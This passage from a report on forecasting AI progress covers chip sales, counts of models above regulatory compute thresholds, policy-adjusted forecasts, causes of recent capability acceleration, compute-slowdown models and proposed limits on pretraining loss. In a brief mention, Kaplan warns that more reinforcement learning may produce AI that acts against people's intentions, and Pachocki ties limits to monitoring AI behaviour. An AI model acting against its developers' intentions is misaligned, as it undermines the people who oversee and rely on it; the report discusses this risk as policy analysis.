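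The total stock of chips reacts to such a break more slowly than sales do, because most of the chips sold before it are still running. Suppose sales had long been growing by a factor of 6 a year, then slowed to a factor of 2.5, and no chips wore out. The stock would still grow by a factor of 3.9 in the first year after the break, 2.9 in the second and 2.6 in the third. Someone who watched only the stock would see a gradual slowdown over three years instead of one sharp change. It is better to look for breaks in quarterly sales, then add up the sales to get the stock.

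However, the worldwide total is a poor proxy for the computing power of the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of these. Their share could rise, and spending suggests that it is rising. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

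A few companies buying a rising share of chips can explain why the leading training runs grew faster than chip sales for several years. That share can't rise indefinitely, but causal models, rather than baselines, should account for the limits on such growth. Spending is also an imperfect guide to training runs because it includes experiments and the cost of serving users.

The best baseline therefore depends on the series. For new chip sales, the trend since 2024 is a good default because it rests on almost three years of quarterly data that do not depend on any one company's announcement. For the leading models, the usual choice is to start from the latest typical value and assume growth of 5 times a year, with a lower rate as an alternative in case recent estimates are too high. For the largest single run, no simple baseline has a good record, so a forecaster should give a range from no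 growth to 5 times a year, which spans a factor of 25 after two years.

### Counting the models above a legal threshold

These differences matter to regulators that plan their staffing around a compute threshold, because they need to know how many models will exceed it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In January 2025 the Biden administration set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in its AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration withdrew that May.

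Kumar and Manning forecast these numbers in April 2025, when about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and two with more than 10²⁶. They first projected total AI compute. Historical data on training runs gave growth of 6.3 times a year, while an outside analysis of chip supply and use gave 3.4. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, for a median of 4.1. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

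Finally, Kumar and Manning divided this training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total, so there were about the same number of models in each power of ten. They assumed this would continue and that the largest model would use between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projected the largest training run from investment, chip performance and training time, with growth by a factor of 4.6 a year in the median scenario. It then distributed the other models below that run in their historical pattern. In the table, Kumar and Manning's range is a 90% interval, while Epoch AI's runs from a conservative to an aggressive scenario.

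| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Later counts provide little evidence so far about the lower threshold. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10²⁵, about what steady growth toward Kumar and Manning's median would produce, but only a few weeks had passed. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, though it thought they were probably below the threshold. The true count on that day could have been from about 33 to 55, even without any forecast error.

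The same list had only two models above 10²⁶, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI called its estimate for Opus 4 speculative. Grok 4 brings the total to three. Epoch AI's median scenario had about 10 such models by the start of 2026 and 30 a year later. The known number looks far too low to match that scenario, but closed developers have published almost nothing about their 2026 models, so most of the shortfall could be missing data. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that some of the shortfall is real. Counting each new Claude model as a 10²⁶ model would have been wrong for most of them.

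The number of models above a compute threshold can keep growing even if the largest training run does not, because other developers can catch up. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. Suppose the largest run stays at 5 × 10²⁶ until the end of 2028 and models remain evenly spread over the powers of ten. The 10²⁵ threshold is 1.7 powers of ten below the largest run, so about 25 new models a year would exceed it. Starting from 33 in mid-2025, the count would reach about 120, which is inside Kumar and Manning's interval. The 10²⁶ threshold is only 0.7 powers of ten below the largest run, so about 10 new models a year would exceed it. That count would reach about 40, just below their interval for that threshold.

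A count of 120 models above 10²⁵ in 2028 would therefore not be evidence that the largest runs had kept growing. The count above 10²⁶ is a better test, but it depends most on closed models. Both calculations leave out models too obscure for Epoch AI's database of notable models, which Kumar and Manning used, so the true counts are probably higher.

A threshold that moves with the frontier would make the number of covered models easier to predict. For a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The regulator would not have to forecast the growth rate, but it would have to know the size of the largest run, which outsiders can no longer estimate with much confidence.

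An accurate count could also miss the models that regulators care about most. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the most capable at the time. On LessWrong, backslashN called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that whether it is bad news depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If training Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods make training about three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still need about 10²⁶.

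## What a baseline without causes cannot forecast

A regulator cannot use any of the baselines so far to predict what a limit on training compute would do, because they use only past values of the series. A trend can be accurate even if it leaves out the causes, as long as compute, research methods and policy keep changing as they did before. But if governments halved the growth of training compute tomorrow, the no-change forecast and the fitted trend would both stay the same.

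A forecasting model's causal content is what it implies about the effect of changing one of the outcome's causes. A model built only on past scores implies that this effect is zero for every cause and at every horizon, which is a poor estimate for any policy that works.

### A break before the forecast and a policy after it

*On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy* (Hendry and Mizon, 1999) illustrates the problem with a story about a finance minister. The minister receives the best available forecast, which comes from a purely statistical method, and dislikes it enough to introduce a major new policy. The method contains no policy variables, so its forecast does not change, and nobody would believe it any more.

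A structural break before the forecast has already affected the latest data, so methods that start from those data, such as intercept correction and differencing, can adjust to it even if no one knows the cause. They cannot adjust to a policy change made after the forecast, because it has not affected any data yet.

Until the mid-1980s, economists measured the cost of holding money in a British checking account by the interest it could have earned elsewhere. The Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on those accounts, which made them much cheaper to hold, and the narrow money supply rose by more than 40% over a couple of years. Hendry and Mizon (2001), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts*, report that equations using the old measure of cost failed badly after 1985 but worked once economists subtracted the new interest payments. A simple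 rule that next period's growth would equal the last period's also kept working, and it required no knowledge of the law. But the rule would have given the same forecast whether or not the government then raised income taxes to slow the growth of money.

A method can forecast best without including any of the true causes. Hendry and Mizon describe an artificial economy in which the exchange rate alone determines national output, until interest rates replace it without the forecaster noticing. After the switch, a no-change forecast can have a smaller average error than a model that includes the correct cause, because the model's estimates come from the old period. So the fact that a method forecasts most accurately is not evidence that it can guide policy.

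A model can also forecast badly and still estimate a policy's effect correctly. For example, a model of the tax and benefit system may accurately predict how much revenue a higher tax rate would raise, yet forecast next year's revenue badly because consumer spending shifted for some other reason.

### Adding the policy effect to a baseline

Hendry and Mizon's remedy uses each model for the part it does well:

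corrected forecast = baseline + (causal forecast with the policy − causal forecast without it)

Suppose the ECI record is 166 and the trend restarted from it forecasts 180 for next year. A causal model fitted before a recent jump forecasts 170. Governments then announce a limit on compute, which lowers the causal model's forecast to 164. The estimated effect of the policy is 164 − 170 = −6 points, so the corrected trend forecast is 180 − 6 = 174.

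The outcome is 174 if the restarted trend would have been right without the policy and the causal model is right about the policy's effect. The table compares the alternatives. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted trend | 180 | −6 |
| Causal model | 164 | 10 |
| Average of the two | 172 | 2 |
| Trend plus policy effect | 174 | 0 |

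Both of the causal model's forecasts start 10 points too low, so subtracting one from the other removes the error. Averaging the trend forecast with the causal model's forecast keeps half of each one's error. In this example the halves partly cancel by luck. If the policy raised scores, the trend and causal forecasts would both be too low, and so would their average.

Hendry and Mizon point out that even an inexact estimate of the effect is useful if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true effect. If the limit lowers the score by 6 points, including any estimate between 0 and −12 points gives a better forecast than leaving the policy out.

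Three faults can make the estimate worthless, and past data may not reveal any of them. The model may include the wrong cause. The link from the policy to the outcome may depend on something else that does not stay fixed. Or the policy may change how people behave, so the old relationship no longer holds. Hendry and Mizon also assume for their mathematics that the causal model was correct before the break. They call that a very strong assumption and don't expect real corrections to be this exact.

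### One jump, four forecasts

Even when nobody changes a policy, knowing about causes can help a forecaster choose between baselines after a break. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model scored 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI. The table shows how much Anthropic's best score would then rise in four cases.

| What happens next | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
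|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress returns to the old line | 0 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| The jump is permanent | 3.4 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Growth is 1.9 times as fast | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.8 |

If progress returns to the old line, the record stands for about five months, until the line reaches it, and the gain over the year is 13.6 − 5.8 = 7.8 points. (With METR's own earlier rate of about 15 points a year, the last gain would be about 29.)

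All four cases have the same score on the day of the jump, so a forecaster cannot use that score to tell them apart. Later scores help only slowly. After three months, a permanent jump and a return to the line differ by only 3.4 points, hardly more than the standard error of 2.8 for the difference between two scores. Someone who has to forecast in April needs a reason from outside the series to think that one case is more likely.

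### Explanations for the accelerations of 2024 and 2026

Todd, writing in the spring of 2026, thought the most plausible explanations for Mythos Preview were a lucky measurement, an unusually large training run, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The first two suggest a return to the old trend. Todd argued that a very large run brings forward progress that would otherwise have come later, and that the company cannot keep increasing its spending at that rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large and was some evidence for such a run.

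If Anthropic's faster growth came from catching up, it would end when the company reached the front. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, and a follower can copy methods that the leaders had to discover. Once it draws level, the best guess is that it would keep the gain from the jump and grow at the industry's rate.

According to Lorica, METR was confident in its November assessment that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025. That conclusion applies to the period as a whole, so one large training run could still have made Mythos Preview more capable than expected for its release date.

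Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, is the usual explanation for the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI notes only that the faster growth roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, provides stronger evidence. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of growth. It is hard to explain without RL, although OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

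Growth from RL may slow once RL makes up a large share of total compute. Suppose a company uses 99 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on RL. Multiplying RL compute by ten raises the total from 100 units to 109, a second tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third raises it to 1,099. If each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, the first two gains together require less than double the original compute, but the third multiplies total compute by more than five. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute. A trend fitted while RL was a small share of compute would then be too steep, and the scores would not reveal this in advance.

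The explanation with the largest consequences is that AI now speeds up AI research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, though METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. Growth rose from 15 to 29 points a year, and 80% of that increase is about 11 points. If METR is right, a rule that stopped Anthropic from using AI in its research would reduce growth to about 18 points a year. The same trend line would also fit if the acceleration came entirely from RL, but then the rule might hardly matter.

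In the spring, Todd had doubted that AI help was large enough. Anthropic's researchers put their own productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold, but Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times, partly because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Research also needs compute for experiments, so a 1.6-fold gain in labor would speed up progress only about 1.2 times. On those numbers, progress rises roughly as productivity to the power of 0.4. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, a factor of about 1.7. By the same rule, that would require a fourfold gain in productivity, the figure the researchers had reported and Todd had doubted. Either AI became much more useful between spring and autumn, or compute limits research less than Todd assumed, or METR's 80% is too high.

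Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's finding as evidence that compute limits research less than some economists had thought. Growth in Anthropic's research labor, counting the work done by AI, had accelerated without a matching acceleration in compute growth. If compute were a strict bottleneck, the extra labor should have made little difference. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and attributes some of the recent speed-up to RL making progress easier.

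Whether faster growth should continue also depends on what caused it. If better AI makes research faster, and faster research makes better AI, growth could rise further above 29 points a year. Davidson is unsure whether this feedback would be strong enough to sustain acceleration without more compute. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it could not settle the matter.

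Explanations have one practical advantage over curves, because forecasters can test them against other data. Todd suggested watching Anthropic's revenue and the rental price of AI chips. If Anthropic was only catching up, its revenue growth should fall toward OpenAI's. More productive AI workers would make each chip more valuable, which should raise its rental price. Chip rental prices had risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. That rise fits the research explanation, but it also fits a surge of customers for AI coding tools.

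### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a small causal model to answer a question that METR's trend line cannot. AI companies may not be able to keep increasing their compute as fast as they have, and a slowdown should affect time horizons. The model starts with

time horizon = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A measures how efficiently training methods use it. If methods become twice as good, A doubles, which has the same effect as doubling C. F is some function that converts the product into a time horizon.

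Better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. If E is experimental compute, then

yearly improvement in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much more progress comes from more experiments, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If F is a power law with exponent γ, this gives

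growth of time horizon = γ × [growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E]

If training and experimental compute both grow in line with a company's total research compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of that total. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore lengthen a doubling time of 7 months to 14.

Each doubling after the slowdown then adds 7 months of delay, so a milestone four doublings away arrives 28 months late. More distant milestones are delayed longer. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay, because models are further from meeting that standard when the slowdown begins.

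Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is 7 years.

They tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used similar methods but different amounts of compute. On a log scale, one shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. The slope of 0.454 means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. There were signs that returns fall at higher compute, which would lengthen the delays. AI that handles one-week tasks would then arrive 7 years late instead of 2.

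The weakest assumption is that only experimental compute improves methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out rapid progress from AI doing research on its own. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would then reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Anthropic's recent record is harder to reconcile with the model, because if growth depends on compute alone and compute growth has not accelerated, capabilities should not have accelerated either.

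The dates already look too late. Models could do tasks of about a working week (40 hours) in November 2026, and METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. Reaching a working month (167 hours) takes 2.1 more doublings, so at that rate models would get there in the middle of 2027. OpenAI's expected slowdown would not have begun by then, so it could not delay this. The forecasting model may still be useful for estimating how a change in compute would alter the path, even if its path without the change is wrong. Hendry and Mizon's correction is for this situation.

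That correction can be applied as a fixed subtraction or as a proportional cut. At the latest rate, the time horizon doubles 3.3 times a year. Whitfill and colleagues' model, fitted to the older trend, has 1.7 doublings a year, or 0.9 if compute growth halves. Subtracting the difference of 0.8 from 3.3 leaves 2.5 doublings a year, while cutting 3.3 by the same proportion, about half, leaves only 1.7. After a year the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 1.75. The choice depends on why growth accelerated, which is disputed. Subtracting makes sense if the extra growth comes from AI labor that the slowdown would not affect, and halving makes sense if it comes from better use of compute.

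### Why training runs may stop getting longer

Growth in training compute can also run into a limit that past data do not show. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But beyond a certain length, a developer would do better to start later and use better chips and methods.

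A simple calculation shows where the limit lies. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date and its training takes d years. A longer run performs more operations, in proportion to d, but it also has to start earlier, with worse technology. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, then

useful compute is proportional to d × e^(−gd)

which is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips, for the same money, by a factor of 1.35. The rate g is therefore ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and 1/g is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate. Its 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

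On past trends, training runs would reach this length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times (5/1.4). After two years, a forecast based on the old trend would be too high by a factor of 2.

Developers could prevent this by using more chips at once, by building data centers faster or spreading a run over several sites. The limit also depends on the pace of research. If methods improved by a factor of 6 a year, the best length for a training run would be 5.7 months. Faster AI research could therefore make the largest runs smaller than the trend implies while making the models better. A trend line fitted to past training compute could not forecast that combination.

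### Limits on pretraining loss

By late 2026, AI companies were themselves proposing policies that would break the trends. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss and argued for using it as a common measure of progress. Pachocki also proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

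Suppose the best model has a log-perplexity of 0.76 and developers agree to stop at 0.70. At the recent rate of decline, 0.156 a year, they would reach the limit in less than five months. The fitted trend gives 0.60 after a year, but the actual value would be 0.70 if everyone kept to the agreement. A no-change forecast made on the day they reached the limit would be exactly right until they lifted it, because of the agreement rather than anything in the past data.

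Capability is much harder to forecast under a limit on pretraining loss, because the limit covers only one stage of training. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, supports shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but a Chinese article on the reply, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reports that it scored 137 on Anthropic's index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the less capable model.

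Kaplan also expects companies to respond by putting more effort into RL, which may be more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. This is Hendry and Mizon's problem of a policy that changes the relationship it relies on. In the past, lower loss and higher capability went together partly because companies worked on both stages of training. A causal model fitted to those years would overestimate how much a limit on loss holds capability back. If it predicted a reduction of 10 points and the true reduction was 4, subtracting its estimate from a baseline forecast would turn an error of 4 points too high into one of 6 points too low.

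Companies might also change the measured loss without changing the model much. Kaplan thinks they could make it worse with almost no downside. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity. Companies are hard to compare even if they are honest. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per piece and makes its models look closer to any fixed limit.

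Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they expect it to slow progress, but they warn that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force. A company that broke the limit, or any company once the limit ended, could use all of those methods at once and return to something close to the old trend.

For a series that had been rising by 14 points a year, a complete six-month pause would leave the score 7 points below the old line. If research continued during the pause, the score might regain most of those 7 points soon afterward, and the old line would be a good forecast again. If the agreement also stopped research, the score would stay 7 points below the line, as after a level shift. A limit on pretraining loss alone would have a smaller effect, since RL could continue. A forecaster therefore has to know what the agreement covers, which past scores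 don't show.

Other proposals would act on different causes. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They worry that companies would relabel their work to avoid the rule, so they prefer a definition that covers too much. Whitfill and colleagues' model can give a rough estimate of such a rule's effect, because they found that OpenAI's compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. A one-time cut of half in research compute would eventually leave the time horizon about one doubling lower than it would otherwise have been, a level shift. Halving the growth rate of compute would instead halve the growth rate of the time horizon, a slope change. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit to prevent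 full self-improvement among the principles for legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### When causal models do worse

A model with causes won't necessarily forecast better. It has more assumptions that can fail and, unlike a no-change forecast, it usually needs forecasts of the causes themselves. Whitfill and colleagues' dates depend on OpenAI's spending plans as of 2025, so an error in those plans becomes an error in the forecast time horizon.

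*WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, October 2026) measured how causal information helps forecasts and how it fails. The experiment took data from simulators of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and added known relationships between causes and outcomes. None of the data are AI metrics. In each of the 37,665 tasks, a forecaster sees a history in which the causes change several times, then predicts the outcome of one more change. The causes in that future either repeat values from the history (a "replay" future) or go beyond anything in it (a "novel" future).

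The table gives the skill of several methods relative to a forecast that repeats the last value.

| Method | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on the causes | 49.0% | −6.7% |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 50.3% |

The regression easily beat the last-value forecast when the future resembled the past. It did slightly worse than the last-value forecast when the future was unfamiliar, even though it had the true future values of every cause, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Many of the relationships were nonlinear, so a regression that fitted well inside the old range could predict poorly outside it. Ashok and colleagues used the simplest form of regression, which ignores the outcome's own recent values, so a better one might have done better on unfamiliar futures.

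New futures were much harder to forecast when several causes changed at once. The regression's skill fell from 12% when one cause changed to −50% when five did, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 75% to 19%. With more experience, the regression's skill on new futures rose from −27% after one past event to 9% after 64.

AI forecasts are closer to the novel futures than to the replays, because the largest companies use more compute almost every year than ever before and change their methods, data and use of AI in research at the same time. The language models' strong results suggest that causal information can still help outside the old range, but those results come from simulated systems in which the forecaster knew which causes mattered. Forecasters have no past example of a common limit on pretraining loss to learn from. A forecaster who adds an estimated effect to a trend should therefore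 give that effect a wide range, including values close to zero in case companies make up the difference with RL.
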